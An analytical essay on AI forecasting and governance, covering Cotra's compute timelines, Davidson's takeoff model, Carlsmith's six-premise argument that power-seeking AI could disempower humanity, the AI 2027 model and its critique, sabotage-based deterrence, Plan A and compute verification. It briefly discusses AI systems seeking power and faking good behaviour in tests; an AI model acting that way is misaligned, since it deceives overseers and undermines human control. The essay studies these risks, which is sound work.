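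The last step was to project when it would become affordable. Computer chips get cheaper, better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, and companies spend more. Suppose, in round numbers close to hers, that training would take 10³⁴ operations with the algorithms of 2020, when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²³. Closing that gap takes 35 doublings. If chips become twice as cheap every 2.5 years, algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years and budgets double every two years, the total is

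0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year.

The system becomes affordable after 35/1.3 ≈ 27 years, in 2047. If it needs 1,000 times as much computation, the date is only about eight years later. If algorithms improve twice as fast, the date is about 2041. An enormous error about biology can therefore shift the date about as much as a modest error about the trends.

Karnofsky summarised the result as a 50 per cent chance by about 2055. Cotra's own median was 2050, according to a participant in a later debate, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

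Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that comparing them can't tell us when AI will arrive. Cotra's very wide range allows for some of this, but not for the possibility that the right answer is unrelated to any of the anchors. Her 2020 median now looks late, but a participant in a later debate doubted that her forecasts had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, but in December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not produce human-level AI.

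Cotra's main skill was modelling. She borrowed the brain estimate, and much of her later disagreement with other forecasters was not about biology. In a 2023 discussion also called *AI Timelines*, she and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected transformative AI much sooner, disagreed partly about whether it would arrive before a burst of spending on computation ran out. Kokotajlo thought it probably would, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards. She has since shown skill at shorter-range forecasting, coming third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, according to Epoch AI.

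### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy analyst, studied how fast AI would improve during takeoff, the period when it can do much of the work of improving itself. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective computation as the first, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

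If effective computation grows tenfold a year, it takes four years to grow by a factor of 10,000. But AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive work can also do some of the research on chips and algorithms. If this doubles the speed of progress after two years, the remaining factor of 100 takes one year instead of two, and takeoff lasts three years. Davidson simulated this feedback in much more detail, and his median estimate was also about three years.

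He borrowed most of the structure from economists, who have long modelled how labour, machines and research produce growth. These models have to represent bottlenecks. If AI makes 90 per cent of the steps in a research project instantaneous but people still do the other 10 per cent at the old speed, the project goes at most ten times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on whether researchers could work around the slow steps, and nobody has data from a world in which machines do most research.

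Economists had reviewed Davidson's earlier report on explosive growth, and he put his takeoff model on a website where anyone could change its settings. A model can still omit an important step for years. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Kokotajlo, changed its own takeoff model to reflect that a company has to train a new system before it benefits from most software improvements. The revised model gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability.

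### Carlsmith's six premises

Unlike those two reports, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) addressed whether people would lose control of AI. He estimated the chance that losing control would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that make plans and understand how power over people would help them. The table gives his argument. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

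| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | AI progress may be slower than expected |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against power-seeking may work, and tests may reveal failures |
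| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may have prompted people to act |
| 5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain even serious failures |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

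or about 5 per cent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The third premise is the most complicated. A system might fake good behaviour in tests, but Carlsmith thought this was a fairly specific behaviour and that people would be looking for it. But a company might also knowingly take the risk because the system was profitable or a competitor was about to release one. The fourth premise becomes more likely if the third is true, because companies are then building systems that are both tempting and unsafe. The fifth premise goes much further than the fourth. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control.

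He was open about how uncertain the numbers were. Low values for every premise gave about 1 per cent and high values about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that he mostly discussed the subject with people who were worried about it.

Carlsmith trained in philosophy, and he carried over the skill of dividing an argument into claims that someone can accept or reject separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concentrates on one idea behind those premises, that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reason to seek power, and argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version of it.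 For example, power could be useful to an AI system without being worth the risk of fighting humans for it. But philosophical training doesn't help someone decide whether premise 5 deserves a probability of 40 per cent or 10 per cent, and for premise 1 Carlsmith relied on his colleagues' forecasts and on expert opinion.

### Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters

Open Philanthropy invited people to review the report and published their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with Carlsmith's replies to some. One academic economist declined to make a review public in this form. The other 12 reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent.

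Good Judgment then asked 21 superforecasters to assess the same premises, as Carlsmith (2023) describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts as a team. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original estimates and those of four reviewers. Among the reviewers, Ben Garfinkel is an AI governance researcher, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Thorstad is a philosopher.

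| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Humans lose power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
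| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They were less worried that a misbehaving system would do enormous damage before people stopped it, or that the damage could grow into a complete loss of control. Without the separate premises, their 1 per cent estimate might have looked like doubt that powerful AI was coming or that it would be hard to align.

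Reviewers from the same discipline did not always agree. The four philosophers gave overall estimates of 0.00002, 2, 3.5 and 12 per cent. Of the two anonymous reviewers, an engineer on an AI research team estimated 2 per cent and an academic computer scientist estimated less than 0.001 per cent.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he did not know how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also considered premise 6 largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special standing. But he recognised that he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him, so their disagreement had to make him somewhat less confident.

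### The trouble with long chains

Some reviewers thought the six-step structure made the answer too low. One reason is that people may treat the steps as more independent than they are. Imagine that AI will turn out to be either easy or hard to control, with equal probability. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered separately, each premise has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying them gives 12.5 per cent. The correct probability that all three are true is

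(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.365,

or nearly three times as much. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since he estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. In practice, it is hard to imagine fully how the world would look if they were.

People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noted that adding ten trivial conditions, each cautiously given 99 per cent, would reduce the total probability to about 90 per cent of what it was. A catastrophe might happen even if a premise were false, and Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two to account for this.

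Lifland complained that the report lists what has to go wrong, when it could equally list what has to go right. Suppose someone names six things that must go well for humanity to keep control and gives each an 80 per cent chance. The same method of multiplying probabilities then gives a 26 per cent chance of success, so changing only the list can make the outlook seem bleak.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak test because, as he says, he had become used to the original numbers. The superforecasters' answers are more informative. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their median for the overall risk was 1 per cent. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. In both cases the overall estimate is higher than the product, as the critics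 predicted, although multiplying a group's medians isn't strictly valid and people may have included other routes to catastrophe in their overall figures.

A shorter argument isn't necessarily more accurate. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, asking about it in a single question makes it easy to forget some of them.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a story, *AI 2027*. It describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027, with one ending in which people slow down and another in which they race ahead. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the team's forecasting record in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He notes that Kokotajlo had published a largely accurate scenario of the next few years in 2021, and that Lifland ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme.

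The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, if the chance were 20 per cent for 2027 and 10 per cent for each of the next eight years, 2027 would be the most likely year, but the cumulative chance wouldn't reach 50 per cent until 2030.

The date depended on when AI would become a "superhuman coder", roughly one that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. To estimate this, the team used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the tasks (in human working time) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025 the horizon for 80 per cent reliability was about 15 minutes, and the team estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought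 a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

They gave a probability of about 40 per cent to an exponential curve, on which the doubling time stays the same, and about the same to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. On that curve, the number of months needed for n doublings is

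4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

The table shows how long each curve takes, counting 167 working hours in a month. It leaves out the part of the model in which AI speeds up AI research.

| Horizon at the start | Horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

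The last row shows a problem with the superexponential formula, which never gives more than 45 months, however large n is. After that, the time horizon is infinite. Under this formula, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, and so could do practically nothing, would still become a superhuman coder in less than four years.

### titotal's criticism

The blogger titotal is a computational physicist who says he has some familiarity with AI but is no expert. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), he examined the team's code and equations and explained this problem, crediting a Reddit user who had tried the 15-nanosecond version. He found that the team had no strong evidence for this curve and had originally treated the 10 per cent figure as certain, although it greatly affected the result.

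titotal also showed that METR's data, only 11 points, were too sparse to distinguish between very different forecasts. He fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The team preferred its second method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. In the write-up, the team fitted a curve to past scores, but titotal discovered that the simulation used Lifland and Jurkovic's own estimates instead of the fit. He first called this a falsehood, then apologised when he noticed that a table in the write-up gave the estimates. He still thought most readers would have assumed that they came from the curve. He also found that a graph the team had circulated as its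 prediction did not come from the model.

Someone who builds simulations for a living knows how to look for mistakes like these, and finding them took little knowledge of AI. titotal mostly avoided questions that did require it, such as how long AI would take to master large software projects. When he went further, he wrote that an AI able to do a task that takes a person a thousand years would be superintelligent, but he withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.

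Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He and Kokotajlo then replied in the comments, accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal $500. They dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, which if anything supported the opposite conclusion, and promised to correct the graph. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and thought the model was the best available. They saw good reason to expect acceleration, because someone who can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year one. They put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 per cent even without the superexponential curve.

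*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. A commenter under titotal's post thought the team had adjusted the model's details to match its intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to, but had "probably implicitly" done so to some extent. If so, the model is evidence of what some good forecasters believed, but much weaker evidence that the data pointed to 2027.

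### How the scenario compared with 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 per cent and assessed some of the other predictions.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | The AI Futures Project's assessment, August 2026 |
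|---|---|
| AI automates much coding by early 2026 | Close to what happened |
| China combines its AI projects and makes computing a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of this |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months behind |
| The leading company is secure against criminal groups and insiders | Not yet, given what AI agents can do |
| AI becomes a much more important issue to the public | The chosen survey showed no progress, making this the largest error |

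The team was grading its own work, but it published its errors along with its successes. Its forecasts of AI's abilities were more accurate than its forecasts of society's response, as in the AI Digest survey. Some errors came from missing evidence. For example, the AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI sped up programming in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study of the question.

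The team's forecasts also moved in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which used a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's newer measurements, and another was that Kokotajlo was so impressed by a new model that he reduced the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

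In August the team added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required factor of 20. The result must then double 4.25 times, from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. But METR's study had found a current factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's employees had reported 4. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 2030.

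This method, the time horizon method and a third based on AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs himself and already had settled views about when AI would arrive. He chose them before seeing the results, but the team acknowledged that it might have been biased without realising it.

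The forecasts then moved much earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down, AI would be good enough at research that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

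AI 2027 has turned out to be a much better guide to the speed of AI progress than the quality of its equations would suggest. titotal's criticisms of the equations remain correct, because a flawed model can give a date close to the right one. Lifland's experience also suggests that the model was not the best part of the forecast. The model's old version gave a median of December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August 2026 he still considered 2030 the better estimate, though three months later the evidence had moved back towards the model's date.

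### Whether transparency gives a licence

titotal could find the mistakes because the team had published its code. In the same way, anyone who disagrees with Carlsmith can replace one of his six numbers and see how much it matters. This is a real advantage over giving only a number, and it is the main thing to be said for Karnofsky's plan of publishing the arguments and waiting for someone to refute them.

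But a report can be open to checking without having passed a check. Hundreds of people had read AI 2027 before it came out, some of them only in part, and almost a million visited the website in the first few weeks. titotal's detailed critique of the timelines model appeared about two months later. *The practical value of flawed models* says its writer had already looked at the code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, yet had not noticed most of what titotal found. Corrections may also fail to reach people who saw the original, and titotal says he had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027.

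Code and graphs can make a forecast look more solid than it is. Lifland agreed that readers might have got the wrong impression, because the write-up lacked a prominent explanation of how much the timelines model relied on judgment. He hesitated to add a warning because it might lead some readers to dismiss a model he considered informative.

Any reader can repeat Carlsmith's multiplication, and a programmer can confirm that a curve goes to infinity, but nobody can check the probability assigned to premise 5. Kokotajlo and Thorstad read the same argument and gave probabilities of 95 and 0.5 per cent respectively. Transparency shows exactly where they disagree, but not who is right. An analyst who publishes everything can therefore speak credibly about the steps that competent critics have tested, but needs other support for the rest, such as a record on similar questions.

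The AI 2027 team is building a track record for short-run forecasts by dating its predictions and grading them in public. But its forecast for 2027 will be harder to grade than it looks, because it assumes that companies go as fast as they can. If they slow down and the predicted events don't happen on time, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong.

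## The skills an AI governance proposal needs

The AI 2027 team forecast what would happen if companies built AI as fast as they could. Anyone who proposes to change that outcome must also make claims about what governments can see, credibly threaten and legally promise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made many such claims in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a widely debated proposal for preventing a race. Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had also chaired a US commission on AI and national security, but none of them is a scholar of deterrence.

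### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would fear that the state might use the technology to dominate them or might lose control of it. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

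A state could first use insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage a model's training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection. Whether this would prevent a race depends on at least five claims.

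| Claim | Who could judge it | What they would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see a dangerous project | Intelligence analysts and AI researchers | Which signs distinguish it from ordinary AI development |
| Sabotage would stop it | Security engineers and AI researchers | How quickly the project could recover |
| The threat is credible | Deterrence scholars and specialists on each government | Whether leaders expect the rival to risk retaliation |
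| The threat is lawful | International lawyers | Which steps count as force, and whether any exception applies |
| The arrangement is stable | Deterrence scholars and military planners | Whether false alarms or better defences would lead to an attack |

Satellites can find a large data centre, but it can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. A better algorithm can also make the same chips much more productive without changing anything visible from outside. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

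Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival has a dangerous project. Spies would detect such a project 80 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / [(0.05 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.1)] = 0.30,

so seven alarms in ten would be false. A statistician can do this sum, but it takes knowledge of spying and of AI to say whether a 10 per cent false alarm rate is realistic. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points to a further assumption, that there is some level of progress which rivals can both detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the first clear sign comes after that point, even excellent spies won't help.

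*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage: cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. If a country doubles its computing power every year, destroying three quarters of it sets the country back two years. The delay could be shorter if engineers have kept a copy of the half-trained model somewhere else.

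The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on whether the threat is credible. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would know had happened, but under MAIM it has to strike first, perhaps on disputed evidence, at a nuclear power that hasn't attacked anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford also doubts that the nuclear parallel holds.

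The law makes open threats harder still. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it, except in self-defence against an armed attack. Some lawyers extend the exception to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model isn't obviously an attack. Bombing a data centre would therefore be much harder to justify than spying on it, with covert hacking in between. States do break the law, but an open threat needs allies and domestic support, which are easier to get for a lawful policy.

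*Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits mutual deterrence with one real advantage, that it would slow both sides down. It also argues that the arrangement could become dangerous if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could put its project out of reach by hardening it. If they are wrong, the better security an engineer would recommend for an AI company would also remove the milder options that peaceful deterrence depends on. Someone trained only in security could easily miss this, because in most of their work better protection has no such drawback.

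In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that they think no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. The task is then to make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to people who call the proposal reckless, since those critics have to say what they would do instead. It is a weaker answer to Arnold, because a state can't deter a project it can't see, however much it fears one. The reply also depends on a prediction about how the American and Chinese governments would behave, which expertise in machine learning does little to support.

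### Plan A, a proposal by forecasters

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a proposal called *AI 2040*. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Governments also prepare to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down, so that nobody could resume the race with much more computing power than before. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

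They say they consulted policymakers, specialists in national security and AI policy, and people who work at the leading AI companies. They also used tabletop exercises and what some of them had learned while working at OpenAI. That is wider consultation than most policy papers get. The list doesn't include weapons inspectors, treaty lawyers or specialists on Chinese politics, though some of the national security experts may have had one of these backgrounds.

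The main method in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail a plausible story in which a policy succeeds. *Plan A* reports that this exposed ideas that seemed good on their own but contradicted other parts of the plan. It also says that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in as much depth. Generalists can use the method to test whether a plan is consistent, but a consistent story can still be mistaken about how a government would act.

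Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the UK government and Google DeepMind, thought this had happened. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers his objections. One supplement had suggested that courts could step in when a regulator does a bad job, which Krier called reinventing judicial review from first principles. He also asked whether the Plan A team knew how the Chinese state works, since the plan expects the public there to see what regulators are doing and why. The team answered that China is losing the race and should come to prefer a deal. That gives China a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't explain why its regulators would become transparent.

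Krier's other main worry was that tools for monitoring data centres would help a government repress people. The team replied that an American president can already take control of an AI company, and that monitoring would let the public and other countries see what the US government can see now. But how far a president's emergency powers go is a question for American lawyers, and forecasters have no special authority on it. The team conceded that it disliked its own solution to AI persuasion, a heavy tax, and wished it had separated its recommendations more clearly from its predictions.

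The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many other responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Several AI safety researchers called Plan A the best plan anyone had written, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised its emphasis on transparency. Kyle Corbitt found the technology plausible but the politics naive, and could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objected that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

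According to Friedman, Plan A's authors individually gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and their analysis put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If the chance of adoption is 10 per cent, the chance that governments adopt the deal and it stays in good shape for a decade is about 0.10 × 0.52, or 5 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption when he spoke to Lawfare, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report a range of 5 to 20 per cent in the summary of a podcast interview with him. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but low odds of adoption still matter to a government that has to choose where to direct its effort.

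### Checking that nobody is training a forbidden model

Both proposals need some way to find out whether a rival is cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous AI development that needs this too. It makes verification central because the parties don't trust each other. Suppose the United States and China agree that data centres may run existing models for customers but may not train new ones. Inspectors would then have to confirm that known data centres do only permitted work and that nobody is training a model in a secret one.

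One possible way to check what a known data centre is running is to measure the electric current its chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the kind of chip most AI runs on, using a coil that an outsider can fit without the operator's help. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. He then hid training by alternating it with permitted work, and the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

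Chip engineering sets the first limit. If each of 100,000 GPUs had its own monitor with the same rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the monitors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, which is too few to estimate the true rate. Engineers could wait for several monitors to agree before calling anyone, but they would have to show that this doesn't let real violations through. Kimpson also chose the five evasion strategies he tested, and a government with years to prepare might think of another.

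Inspection practice sets another limit, because the monitor has to learn from an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the mistake was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. But if an operator secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. A better coil would not fix this. Someone has to control the room, the machines and the software while the recording is made, which is work for an experienced inspector.

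*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. But governments have reasons to refuse. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses a trade-off between transparency and security, since an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to steal secrets. It also discusses how hard it is to prove a negative, since no number of clean inspections can rule out a secret data centre that violates the agreement.

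Plan A tries to estimate how many AI chips could stay hidden. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that tracing chips through sales records and the few factories that make them should find 98.5 per cent. If the world had 20 million AI chips, 300,000 would still be missing. An inspector can't say whether that is few enough, because that depends on what someone could train with them. Plan A estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to become decisive. This is a forecast about algorithms, which have often surprised both specialists and forecasters.

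Treaty law sets a third limit by determining which verification methods anyone may use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that require access for inspectors and those that require agreements about advanced hardware. For the second and third groups, somebody has to negotiate who may enter, what they may record and what happens after an alarm. Lawyers also have to define "training". Developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so much of the work consists of generating answers, as it does when a model serves customers. A definition that ignores this overlap might permit some of the training it was meant to ban.

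An agreement also has to last. Alexander mentions that the nuclear "treaty" with Iran barely survived two years. The US State Department had described it as a set of political commitments rather than a treaty. A president can make such commitments without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and the next president can abandon them more easily. A forecaster who counts the Iran deal as a failed treaty puts it in the wrong class of past cases. Formal treaties may not last either. Russia suspended New START, which limited nuclear warheads, in 2023.

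NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach. It predicts that China will cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. These precedents are a good reason to insist on verification, but they don't show that verification would fail. The paper's stronger objection is that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and two countries with equal numbers of chips may have very different abilities.

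The technical work alone is too broad for one specialist. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss methods from cryptography, sensors, secure hardware and mathematical proof. In December, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools were not ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David says he is not an expert and used AI agents heavily, but his judgment on readiness is credible because Alexander, who favours the plan, also thinks the technology would take one to two years.

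### What official panels and auditors must know

Institutions that need advice on AI have had to define who is qualified to give it. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the authorities on the most capable general-purpose models and can alert them to serious risks. Under Article 68, members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must also ensure fair gender and geographical representation.

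The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in August 2025. Its resolution calls for 40 members, balanced by region and gender, with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields and an interdisciplinary perspective. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These criteria are broader than the EU's, but they don't list the disciplines the panel needs. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so a proposal to deter rivals by sabotage would fall largely outside it.

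Auditors have a more detailed standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It applies to organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. These certifiers must show that their auditors understand AI as well as auditing. Under the general certification standard it builds on, the audit team must be competent as a whole, and technical experts can fill gaps. This is sensible for a subject that covers many fields. But certifying a management system doesn't show that a particular model is safe, and it takes different skills from testing whether a model can evade its monitors.

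Neither panel's criteria include a record of accurate judgments that others have checked, such as forecasts with known outcomes. Nor do they cover knowing when to defer to another field, the condition that Levy and Varley place on outsiders. An excellent machine learning researcher could meet every criterion in Article 68 and still be a poor judge of whether a treaty would hold.

Personal independence may not be enough either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Expert staff can still do sound tests under such an arrangement, but outsiders have less reason to trust what the centre chooses to publish.

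### Whether citizens can judge the aims alone

It is attractive to have citizens judge a proposal's goals and specialists judge whether it would achieve them, because no professional qualification covers how much freedom to give up for safety. Similarly, the UN panel's mandate is to produce reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates reasons to think that Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals from reasons to think that it would destroy things the critic cares about. This distinction is useful because evidence about chips can answer the first kind of objection but not the second.

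The division is hard to maintain, however, because support for a slowdown depends heavily on whether someone expects superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz thinks it is likely to come soon, but says that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A. Two people with identical values can therefore reject each other's aims because their forecasts differ, so a vote on the aims would partly be a vote on the forecast.

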